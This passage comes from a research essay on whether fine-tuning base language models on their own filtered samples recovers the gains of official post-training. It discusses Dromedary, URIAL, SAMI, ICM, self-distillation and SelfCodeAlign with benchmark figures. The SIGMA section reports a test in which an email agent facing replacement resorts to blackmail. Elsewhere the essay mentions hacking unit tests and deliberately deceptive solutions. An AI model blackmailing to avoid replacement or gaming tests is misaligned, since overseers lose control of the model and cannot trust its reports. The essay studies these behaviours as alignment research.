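| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement is in harmlessness. Each category has only about 50 comparisons, so the rise in honesty from 0.72 to 0.74 amounts to a single comparison, but the harmlessness gain is too large to dismiss that way. LLaMA-65B was tested with the same prompt as Dromedary, including a description of an assistant that steers users away from harmful requests, so the gain goes beyond what the prompt alone provided. Still, the test only requires choosing the safer of two finished answers, which is easier than writing a safe one.

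The results for written answers are weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.53 for the base model to 0.61 for the final Dromedary. The third-stage model shows where some of the truthfulness came from. Its share of truthful answers was 0.74, against 0.57 for the base model, but its share of truthful and informative answers was only 0.57. About 17% of its answers were therefore true without telling the user much, compared with 4% for the base model. (The base model's figures come from an earlier paper, so the test conditions may not match exactly.)

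GPT-4 also compared the assistants' answers to open-ended questions. Dromedary, with two sample conversations in its prompt, beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did worst against those two on general knowledge, role-play, common sense and writing.

None of these results gives a recovered share. ChatGPT has a different base model, and Vicuna is the smaller LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca-65B shares Dromedary's base model but had only light post-training. Dromedary beat Alpaca-65B on both benchmarks, so the base model's own text was better training material here than Alpaca's 52,000 answers from a post-trained model.

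Vicuna's result is harder to reconcile with the selection view. Training on ChatGPT's text raised LLaMA-13B's score for truthful and informative answers from 0.41 to 0.84, a gain of 43 points. Dromedary's larger base model gained only 8 points from training on its own text. Dromedary's prompt may have been poor at drawing out informative answers, so the difference doesn't prove that Vicuna acquired something LLaMA-13B could never have written. It does show how much an experimenter can miss by relying on one prompt and a light filter.

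### What the human-written lines supplied

Sun and colleagues count fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. If we assume two bits per token for illustration, the 1,800-token prompt holds about 450 bytes, or about a seventieth of a bit for each of the 258,878 answers. The prompt therefore can't have specified what the individual answers said about cooking eggs or sorting lists.

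A prompt could supply anything the answers had in common, because it would need to state that only once. Much of what makes a model seem like an assistant is shared across its answers, such as the persona, the tone, the layout and the habit of declining certain questions.

Three of the five examples open with "As an AI language model" and then decline to answer in full because the assistant lacks information about a future president, a private individual or the weather. Dromedary copied this pattern closely when the team asked how to get into someone else's online accounts. It began with the same phrase, said it was unable to give instructions, and offered a numbered list of related points, as the example about the president does. People had written that form into the prompt, so the base model didn't have to find it among its own samples.

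Other developers' post-training may have indirectly shaped Dromedary, even though none of their models wrote its answers to the training prompts. Sun and colleagues took ideas for their principles from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written rules. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, also uses the phrase "as an AI language model".

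A good reply for the selection view is that none of the five examples shows a request being refused because it is harmful. The base model had a one-sentence rule about harm and some examples of declining for other reasons, and it combined them. In one sample from the second stage, a user asks for the most lethal narcotic. In its thoughts, the model identifies the topic as illegal and cites the first principle, and it then declines to answer. The prompt didn't list forbidden subjects, so the model's treatment of narcotics as forbidden came from pretraining. Sun and colleagues chose that sample as an illustration, so it shows that such refusals occurred but not how often.

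They left removing individual principles to future work, so their results can't show which lines of the prompt affected the answers. An experimenter could find out with fairly little work by deleting the rule about harm, or rewriting the examples without the stock phrase, and drawing the answers again.

The final trained model, Dromedary, also didn't always apply the prompt's lessons. In one example, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun is (he is the paper's first author), and the assistant replies that it has no information about him. Asked the same question, Dromedary invented a professor born in 1966. In another example, the assistant explains that it can't check the weather. Asked about the weather in New York, Dromedary gave the city's population and area, apparently following a different example, in which the assistant recites an encyclopedia entry on alpacas.

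### How close prompting alone comes

If a good prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant, fine-tuning may be little more than a convenience. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* introduced URIAL, a prompt for this purpose with general instructions and three worked examples. Unlike Dromedary's prompt, it shows the assistant refusing a request because it is harmful. A user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines and suggests other steps.

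Lake and colleagues compared the plain base model, the base model with URIAL, and Llama 2 Chat on the disputed questions and a second set of 50 open-ended ones. GPT-4 judged the answers. Since all three share one base model, the recovered-share formula applies with the URIAL-prompted model in place of the own-sample model.

| Score out of 5 | Base | Base with URIAL | Llama 2 Chat | Share recovered by the prompt |
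|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions: helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 70% |
| Disputed questions: factuality | 2.30 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 68% |
| Disputed questions: depth | 1.49 | 3.18 | 4.48 | 57% |
| Open-ended questions: helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 | 68% |
| Open-ended questions: factuality | 3.43 | 4.56 | 4.62 | 95% |
| Open-ended questions: depth | 2.36 | 3.46 | 4.72 | 47% |

A few hundred words of prompt thus recovered roughly two thirds of the gain in helpfulness and about half of the gain in depth. Llama 2 Chat's answers were about twice as long as the prompted ones, which must account for some of the difference in depth. According to Fränken and colleagues, URIAL matched both Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat in the original tests. The gap that Lake and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to model size, and they caution that the largest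 models may behave differently.

Lake and colleagues also compared the content of the base and Chat models' answers. The base model mostly answered disputed questions with yes or no, and different samples took different sides. Llama 2 Chat usually presented both sides in one answer. Information that appeared in a base sample but not in the Chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that a post-trained model's answer is like a summary of the useful parts of many base samples.

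This creates a difficulty for own-sample training that the paper doesn't discuss. A filter can only keep or reject whole answers. It can't combine a good "yes" and a good "no" into a balanced reply, so at least one sample must already be balanced. Prompting helps, because the base model presented both sides more often with URIAL than without it.

The prompted model also keeps more variety than the post-trained one. On the disputed questions, five answers to the same question shared on average 17% of their distinct word stems for the plain base model, 23% with URIAL and 36% for Llama 2 Chat. Variety is useful when a filter chooses among the samples. Liu (2026), an independent researcher, found a larger contrast in Qwen3-14B in the preprint *The Alignment Tax*. All ten sampled answers to a question were effectively the same on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for its post-trained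 version. The effect was much smaller in some other model families.

Lake and colleagues then tested whether a base model could reproduce Llama 2 Chat's answers almost exactly. On the open-ended questions, the prompt that came closest gave the base model GPT-4's summary of the Chat model's answer to the same question. With the best prompts, the closest of five base-model samples had a word overlap of 0.33 with the Chat model's answer, while two answers from the Chat model overlapped by 0.34 on average. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues take this as evidence that current post-training captures useful base-model behaviour but doesn't extend it.

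That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Comparing the best of five samples with an average favours the base model, and the summary adds new information about each answer, which a fixed list of principles can't do. If the decision to cover a certain point came from post-training, the summary gave the base model the result of that decision. These samples would be excluded from own-sample training under the rule that outside text may not include the answer to the prompt. The URIAL results are better evidence, though less striking.

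An assistant has to refuse some requests and not others. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) gave the Mistral-7B base model a constitution of two principles, which asked for detailed answers and for lawful alternatives to harmful requests. The model declined to reveal an actor's email address or suggest pranks with a pen, but it gave instructions for picking a lock. Although the constitution didn't mention apologising, the researchers removed training answers that began "I'm sorry" so that the model wouldn't learn to be evasive.

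This base model could write a refusal when prompted, but it was poor at identifying which requests called for one. A few examples don't establish a refusal rate. Measuring one would take many samples per request, on both harmful and harmless requests, with and without the guiding prompt. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The result could also depend on how much assistant text was in the base model's pretraining data.

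### What fine-tuning adds beyond the prompt

In theory, a network trained by perfect context distillation would reproduce p(y|x,c) without seeing the prompt c. It would answer just as the prompted model does, and the only benefit would be freeing the context the prompt had taken up (about 1,700 tokens for Dromedary).

Sun and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model with the full prompt. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalises. Two simpler causes could also contribute. They discarded 29% of the prompted answers, so the training set was probably better than the prompted model's average output. They also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5, so the training set favoured likely words more strongly than the model's own distribution does.

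Fine-tuning also frees the context window for more guidance. Suppose a prompt multiplies each answer's probability by some weight, and the network has fully absorbed that effect. The experimenter can then add a second prompt, whose weight multiplies the first, and distil again. Dromedary's fourth stage did this with a prompt asking for longer answers, but the overall HHH score fell from 0.85 to 0.83. In principle, repeating the process could build in far more guidance than would fit in a single context, although each round also passes on any mistakes.

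Fränken and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They gave their fine-tuned model and the base model the same constitution in the prompt at test time, so any difference between the two must come from the training. Their method, SAMI, is meant to make a base model respond more strongly to written principles. It starts from conflicting constitutions, for example one requiring detailed answers and another requiring vague ones.

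1. The model answers the same question under two different constitutions.
2. The experimenter computes the probability of each answer under each constitution, which gives a two-by-two table.
3. Training raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution relative to the mismatched pairs.
4. The new model writes the next batch of answers, and training starts again from the base model.

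SAMI is designed to increase the mutual information between constitution and answer for a given question. This is the average of log [p(y|x,c) ÷ p(y|x)], which by the soft-filter identity equals the average of log [p(c|x,y) ÷ p(c|x)]. In other words, SAMI trains the model so that the prompt filters its answers more strongly. If the constitution made no difference to the base model's answers, SAMI would have nothing to amplify. Fränken and colleagues say that at least a weak initial link is necessary.

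After three rounds, GPT-4 judged that the trained Mistral-7B followed the constitution better than its base model on 66% of helpfulness requests and 77% of harmlessness requests. These figures are corrected for length. The final model was trained from the base model for only six steps, on 768 examples. So little training is easier to explain as strengthening an existing link than as building a new one. Longer training tended to produce gibberish.

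SAMI's answers also beat those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the conventionally post-trained version of the same base model, on 54% and 57% of requests in two sets of 250. With sets this size, chance alone makes each figure uncertain by about 3 points, so the 54% result is close to a tie. The judge scored only how well an answer followed the constitution, which is what SAMI trains for, so a user who wanted a generally good assistant might rank the two models differently.

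SAMI imports less than Dromedary in one respect, since it uses no worked examples. Claude Opus, a post-trained model, wrote the principles for these dialogue tests, and the researchers shortened them by hand. But the strength of the model writing the principles seems to have mattered little, because in a test on summarising Reddit posts, principles by the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct did about as well as those by Claude Opus. The researchers also trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with 15 principles, such as writing like a pirate, and held back five others. When the trained model reasoned before summarising, its win rates over the base model were 68% on the principles from training and 67% on the new ones, so it had apparently become better at following such instructions in general.

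These experiments all began with true base models, but much of the related work did not. Constitutional AI, as Sun and colleagues point out, needs a model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) call their starting point, Qwen 3.6-27B, a "base model", but they also say their method assumes a post-trained model that can reason. A success for SIGMA is therefore evidence about how far an existing assistant can improve itself, but not about what pretraining alone supplied.

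SIGMA helps separate the effect of a prompt from that of a filter. The model generates difficult ethical situations from a "Model Spec", a document describing how it should behave. With the whole document in context, it writes 16 answers to each situation, judges them, and is trained on the best one that fully complies. On a test in which an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or worse, the rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

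For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on simpler prompts of its own, with one answer per prompt, written with the document in context and not filtered afterward. In a pilot, every such answer had satisfied the judge, so a filter would have removed nothing. Misconduct fell to 11.6%, a drop about nine tenths as large as SIGMA's. When a model already understands the guidance well, the soft filter of having the document in context can produce nearly all of the reduction. A base model has more trouble following such a document, so the hard filter has more answers to remove.

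## Choosing which samples to keep

Suppose a base model becomes an assistant after training on its own samples, which GPT-4o selected. The base model could write all of those samples after pretraining alone, but the choice of which to keep depended partly on OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4o.

The table ranks five kinds of filter by how much they bring in from outside the base model, starting with the least.

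| Filter | What comes from outside |
|---|---|
| None | The prompts and the sampling settings |
| The model's own judgement | Also the wording of the question it answers, such as "is this correct?" |
| A program that checks answers | Test cases, reference answers or a rule that defines success |
| Human raters | People's opinions of each answer |
| A stronger model | The judge's knowledge, and the preferences it acquired in its own post-training |

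The ranking is based on what each filter can select for, not on how many bits its choices carry, since a choice among 64 answers carries at most six bits whoever makes it. A program that runs code against tests doesn't take tone into account, while a human rater can react to anything in an answer. A stronger model can too, and its quirks affect every judgment, whereas those of many human raters partly cancel out. The order of human raters and a stronger model is debatable, but the model is the more awkward choice for this experiment because its preferences are a product of post-training.

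### How a judge passes on its preferences

Suppose one in ten of a base model's answers ends with an offer of further help, and a judge is six times as likely to accept an answer that does as one that doesn't. The odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, so 40% of the kept answers end with such an offer. The base model wrote all of these answers, but the judge's selection made the offers more common in the training set, and fine-tuning teaches the model to make them about that often.

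Preferences can also combine. If the judge favours three unrelated habits in the same way, answers with all three go from one in 1,000 to about one in 16. Such a filter accepts at most one sample in 64, which is practical. The trained model would then regularly write in a style that the base model used once in 1,000 answers. This is still selection, because a realistic number of samples would include such answers, but the judge determined which of the base model's many styles to keep.

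Using the base model as its own judge avoids the problem, but base models are poor judges when asked directly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that, even with a highly optimised prompt, base models often did no better than chance at judging whether an answer was true, whether a solution was correct, or whether one response was better than another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gets much better judgements from the same models by having them judge many statements together.

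### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts with a set of unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the best way to mark each one true or false. It scores a complete set of labels as

U = α · P − I

P is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To compute it, the experimenter hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

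Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | Contradictions |
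|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The first row labels honesty and correct code as harmless. The second reverses every label and is just as consistent, so only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favors the first row over it. The third labels both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless, which makes its labels hard to predict from one another. The labels in the last row contradict each other, even though a model that sees three statements marked true will readily guess that the fourth is too.

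Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50. In this example, the last row would then have the highest score, about −12 compared with −21 for the first, because two contradictions subtract only two points. But they found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a thousand statements, so ICM searches step by step:

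1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a statement, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically tied to a labelled one.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two statements involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
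5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can return to statements it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. In a test that began with entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. Once the search ends, the experimenter fine-tunes the base model on the final labels so that it can judge new statements.

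### How the model's own labels compared

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from several sources. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting judges.

| Task | Model's own labels (ICM) | True labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| School mathematics: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
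| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Blog posts: which author is male? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels were nearly as useful as the true ones. On Alpaca, they led to better predictions than human labels did, but each human training label came from a single annotator, while the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. On the blog-post task, people identified the male author only about 60% of the time, which shows that human raters can be a worse filter than the model.

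GPT-4o's labels came last on every task, so using labels from an outside model doesn't guarantee better training data. The comparison also reflects a difference in method, because GPT-4o voted on each statement separately, while ICM considered the statements together. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels produced almost the same score as the human labels, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in GPT-4o's post-training may limit how well it judges helpfulness. If so, training on its labels would pass that limit on to the next model.

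Wen and colleagues tested whether these tasks tolerate bad labels, in which case any fairly accurate set would have worked. They flipped some true labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. As examples in a prompt, these labels gave substantially worse results than ICM's. ICM's mistakes seem to do less harm because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

### The Claude 4 Sonnet-based assistant

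Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant. They took 5,000 pairs of outputs and had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model label statements of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The pairs were too long to fit together in one context, so the team used a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part and relabels the part left out. They trained a reward model on the final labels, then used reinforcement learning against it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on production-grade human labels.

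The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model already contains a usable standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the experiment isn't a pure case of training a model on its own samples.

Reinforcement learning draws its samples from a model that changes during training, so by the end of 250,000 episodes, the assistant could have been learning from answers that the original base model would almost never have written.

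Wen and colleagues also don't name the model that wrote the 10,000 outputs in the pairs. They describe the material as production data, so earlier post-trained assistants may have written some of it. If they did, the reward model learned its standard by comparing text the base model didn't write, even though the base model produced the labels.

A production-grade reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. It wasn't used to train either one, but its scores were the measure of parity. If it was trained on similar human labels, it might favour the assistant trained on human labels, which would make the tie more impressive. Its scores would also not reflect any fault that Anthropic's reward models fail to detect.

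The assistants performed similarly, but the reward models used to train them differed. The one trained on human labels scored higher on average on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On two of the harder parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, but this one scored 66%.

### A standard the model does not hold

Wen and colleagues designed one task to defeat their method, ICM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and the team always labeled that poem the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than chance.

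The base model failed because nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun makes a poem better, so it could not apply that standard when judging. Coverage was not the problem, since a base model can write a poem about the sun and recognise one. Labels based on the sun would probably be coherent, because a model that saw enough of them could work out the rule, but so would labels based on many other rules.

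Telling the model in one sentence that poems about the sun are better would probably have been enough. The standards for an assistant include both concepts the model already understands and preferences it would need to be told. "Helpful" and "honest" are ordinary words used throughout the pretraining data, so a base model has a good idea of what they mean. A developer's particular choices, such as which legal but risky requests to refuse, are more like the preference for the sun. An experimenter who relies on the model's own judgement should expect to recover the familiar concepts much more easily than the developer's choices. Wen and colleagues propose that people write down the principles and that ICM label which answers follow them. They add that people would still need to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

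### Why coherent answers might be true

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the supervision in methods like ICM comes from pretraining. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log probability the model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but conditions each label on all the others.

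One of their examples shows how judging answers together changes the result. A model estimates that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that nobody puts it on just one. Everyone else puts mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. When each food is judged separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the joint probability of mustard and ketchup is only 17.5%, compared with 30% for mayonnaise on both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer.

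Coherence can also reveal falsehoods that are convincing on their own. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one alone. But the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so the measure might not work as well on mistakes that arise naturally.

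The theory connects coherence with regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a model doesn't overfit a few examples. A set of answers with high joint probability takes few bits to describe. If the description takes L bits and the experimenter has N labelled examples, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

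√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N]

For L = 100, N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the bound allows a difference of 32 percentage points. It explains why coherence should help, but it is too loose to predict how much.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model that measures coherence is as close as possible to the source of the data, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best one available. They note that the best lower bound need not give the best results in practice, and they haven't tested coherence against other forms of regularisation. Their explanation of why it should work to optimise coherence alone, as ICM nearly does, is a conjecture with a heuristic argument.

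One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining leads a model to assign low probability to claims that conflict with its training data, including most coherent falsehoods. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their reply is weakest where the pretraining data consistently repeats a mistake.

Pushing coherence too far can also do harm. In one experiment, a post-trained one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, although choosing it in hindsight exaggerates the peak. Qiu and colleagues noticed that after many rounds the text sometimes seemed unnatural to human readers.

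### Training with no filter

Measuring what a filter contributes requires a comparison with training on unfiltered samples. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing that comparison. The team, from Apple, had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, never ran the code, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

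All six models improved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, going from 42.4% of problems solved at the first attempt to 55.3%. The others gained between 2 and 8 points. All six had already been post-trained to follow instructions or to reason, although the paper calls them "base" models.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one continuation is right, such as a particular value after "if n ==". At a *fork*, several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. A high sampling temperature evens out the probabilities, which helps the model explore at forks but causes errors at locks. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but limits exploration at forks.

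Most of the models were trained on samples generated at a high temperature with *truncation*, which removes the least likely words at each step. Truncation leaves little besides the right word at a lock but keeps several good options at a fork. A model trained on these samples becomes less likely to choose a wrong word at locks, so it can then use a higher temperature to explore at forks.

In a toy version with one fork followed by three locks, training raised the probability of the right choice at each lock from 75% to 94.8%. This raised the chance of passing all three from 42% to 85% before any temperature adjustment. With each model at its best temperature, overall success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%.

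Adjusting the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct raised its score by only about one point, compared with 12.9 points from training, so temperature alone does not explain the gain. The evidence is less clear for GPT-OSS-20B because the team tested the trained version with truncation and the original without it. This difference may explain part of the 5.3-point gain.

Truncation is also a kind of filter, using the model's own probabilities to reject words instead of whole answers, so the method is closely related to sharpening. But Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on samples drawn at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of these samples contained no usable code, and many drifted into gibberish in several languages. At its best checkpoint and temperature, the trained model still reached 48.1%, a gain of 5.7 points, as long as truncation was used at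 test time.

Fine-tuning on mostly useless text raised the score, so a higher score after training on carefully filtered text doesn't prove that the filtering helped.

Despite these gains, scores fell on some other tests, especially for smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME, often because it wrote a block of code instead of the required number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the same test. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on most of the other tests.

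### Adding the model's own verdicts

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, compared training with and without a filter. They also started from post-trained models, the Qwen3 series with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then checked every solution in three ways:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone, and compared the guess with the real question.
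2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

Each check ran five times, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject a solution. Lee and Liang kept the first solution to each problem that passed everything. The table shows the change in score for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over two tests in each subject. (The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large as those in the last column because it adds the two tests together.)

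| Subject | Trained on unfiltered samples | Trained on samples that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 points | +8.4 points |
| Science | +3.3 points | +5.6 points |
| Code | −1.6 points | +4.2 points |

Unfiltered training produced more than half of the gain in science and more than a quarter in mathematics, but made the model worse at code. Reporting only the last column would have overstated the filter's effect in science and mathematics and understated it in code.

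The result for code seems to contradict the Apple study, but the two teams used different versions of the Qwen3 models, problems and sampling settings. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used temperatures above 1 with the Qwen models and also chose new settings for testing. If the locks-and-forks explanation is right, sampling settings matter a great deal, and the two results may be compatible.

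The judge's design also affects the gain. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with one short question about correctness, still asked five times, the gain in mathematics dropped from 8.4 to 4.9 points. The model and its samples were the same, so the difference came from how people had designed the checks. Self-judgement therefore includes some outside help through its instructions. Lee and Liang also used test problems with known answers to decide which checkpoint to keep, which adds a little more outside help.

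Keeping every solution that passed, instead of the first for each problem, also reduced the gain to 4.9 points. This may be partly because easy problems yield many acceptable solutions and so take up more of the training set. Some of these differences are unreliable, though. Increasing the number of repeats from three to five doubled the mathematics gain with eight samples per problem but slightly reduced it with four.

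Lee and Liang also ran the whole procedure on each test problem without further training the 4-billion-parameter model, which took up to 168 calls to the model per problem. This scored 68.0% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 59.3% for a single attempt. After training, the model scored 69.3% in a single attempt. Training had apparently built the benefit of the filter into the model, much as the theory of sharpening predicts. But post-training had already shaped both the writing and the judging of answers, so the experiment can't show how well a base model would have filtered its own answers.

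## How much one round of training recovers

In two experiments, researchers trained a true base model on its own filtered answers and also tested the developer's official assistant, built on the same base. The results let us calculate how much of the assistant's gain over the base model this training recovered. For computer code, one round recovered about two thirds of the gain on the main test. For a family of counting problems, it recovered less than a third at best and sometimes made the model worse, even though the base model could solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts.

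### How SelfCodeAlign makes its training data

In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) set out to build a programming assistant without answers from people or a stronger model. Their main base model was CodeQwen1.5-7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters.

1. **Seeds.** The team extracted about 5 million documented Python functions from The Stack, a large public collection of code. They kept about 250,000 after removing near-duplicates, functions with type errors and anything that resembled a test problem.
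2. **Concepts.** The base model listed the programming ideas in each function.
3. **Tasks.** From those ideas, and a randomly chosen difficulty and type, the base model wrote a new task. In one case, a short function for email addresses led to a request for a class that extracts domains, splits web addresses and searches text.
4. **Answers and tests.** The base model wrote several answers to each task, each with its own test cases.
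5. **Filter.** A program ran the tests and discarded the answers that failed. The team kept one passing answer per task, chosen at random.

This produced 74,000 pairs of tasks and answers, on which the team fine-tuned the original base model.

The outside help consisted of the seed functions and 21 worked examples, with at most eight examples in each prompt. Another base model, StarCoder2-15B, screened the seeds by rejecting functions with poor documentation. None of these sources supplied an answer to a training task, so the procedure fits the definition of own-sample training. The screening seems to have mattered little. In a smaller run, using random code snippets as seeds lowered the score on HumanEval+, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, from 65.2% to 64.0%, a difference of two problems.

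The filter also adds less outside information than most programs that check answers, because the model wrote the test cases. It selects answers that agree with the model's own tests, without an independent check that those answers are right.

### The recovered shares for code

The table compares the base model, the own-sample model and the official assistant, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. Scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and the shares are calculated with the formula.

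| Test | Base | Own-sample | Official chat | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: short functions | 45.7 | 67.1 | 77.7 | 67% |
| MBPP+: short functions | 60.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 71% |
| EvoEval: altered HumanEval problems | 36.2 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench: contest problems from May 2023 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 50% |
| DS-1000: data science | 32.4 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 46% |
| ClassEval: whole classes | 23.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 100% |
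| CanItEdit: editing code | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 40% |

HumanEval+, EvoEval and DS-1000 are the most informative rows, because the official assistant was more than 11 points ahead of the base model on each. On CanItEdit the gap was only 1.5 points, so recovering 40% of it means very little. The 100% for ClassEval is based on four classes out of 100, and the own-sample model scored slightly below the base model on individual methods. On LiveCodeBench, the own-sample model solved about six more of the 400 problems than the base model did. On the problems from September 2023 onwards, which the models are less likely to have seen in pretraining, the share of the gap recovered was 79%.

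The lower share on DS-1000 may reflect the choice of prompts, since Wei and colleagues say their training data included little data science code. If so, a wider range of tasks might have recovered more from the same base model.

A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, gave a similar result. Training on its own data raised its HumanEval+ score from 44.5% to 65.9%. Its official assistant scored 75.0%, so the self-trained model recovered 70% of the official assistant's gain over the base model. According to Wei and colleagues, the developers of both official assistants either used proprietary data or did not disclose their training methods. We therefore can't tell what produced the rest of the gain, which could have come from stronger models' answers, reinforcement learning or simply more varied prompts.

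### How much the filter contributed

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller set of seeds and changed only the rule for choosing answers. The base model wrote about 27,700 tasks, and 15,600 of them had at least one answer that passed its tests. Each trained model in the table learned from 15,600 pairs.

| Answers used for training | HumanEval+ | Share of the official assistant's gain |
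|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.7 | 0% |
| Only answers that failed | 57.9 | 38% |
| Random answers, about a quarter of which passed | 61.6 | 50% |
| Only answers that passed | 65.2 | 61% |

Training on answers that failed their tests still raised the score by 12.2 points, compared with 19.5 points for answers that passed. Some of the failed answers were probably correct, because the same model wrote the tests, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that those tests can be wrong. But even a wrong answer can teach a base model to treat the prompt as a request, write one complete solution and stop. Much of the recovered share on HumanEval+ may therefore come from learning to respond in the right form, and the comparison can't separate that from programming skill.

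The filter still helped. The model trained on passing answers scored 3.6 points higher (six more problems solved) than the model trained on random answers. Training on all 27,700 random answers instead of 15,600 did not change the score.

### Learning from one's own text or a teacher's

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeQwen1.5-7B on answers to the same 74,000 tasks from a stronger model, GPT-4o. CodeQwen1.5-7B then scored 65.9% on HumanEval+, compared with 67.1% after training on its own answers.

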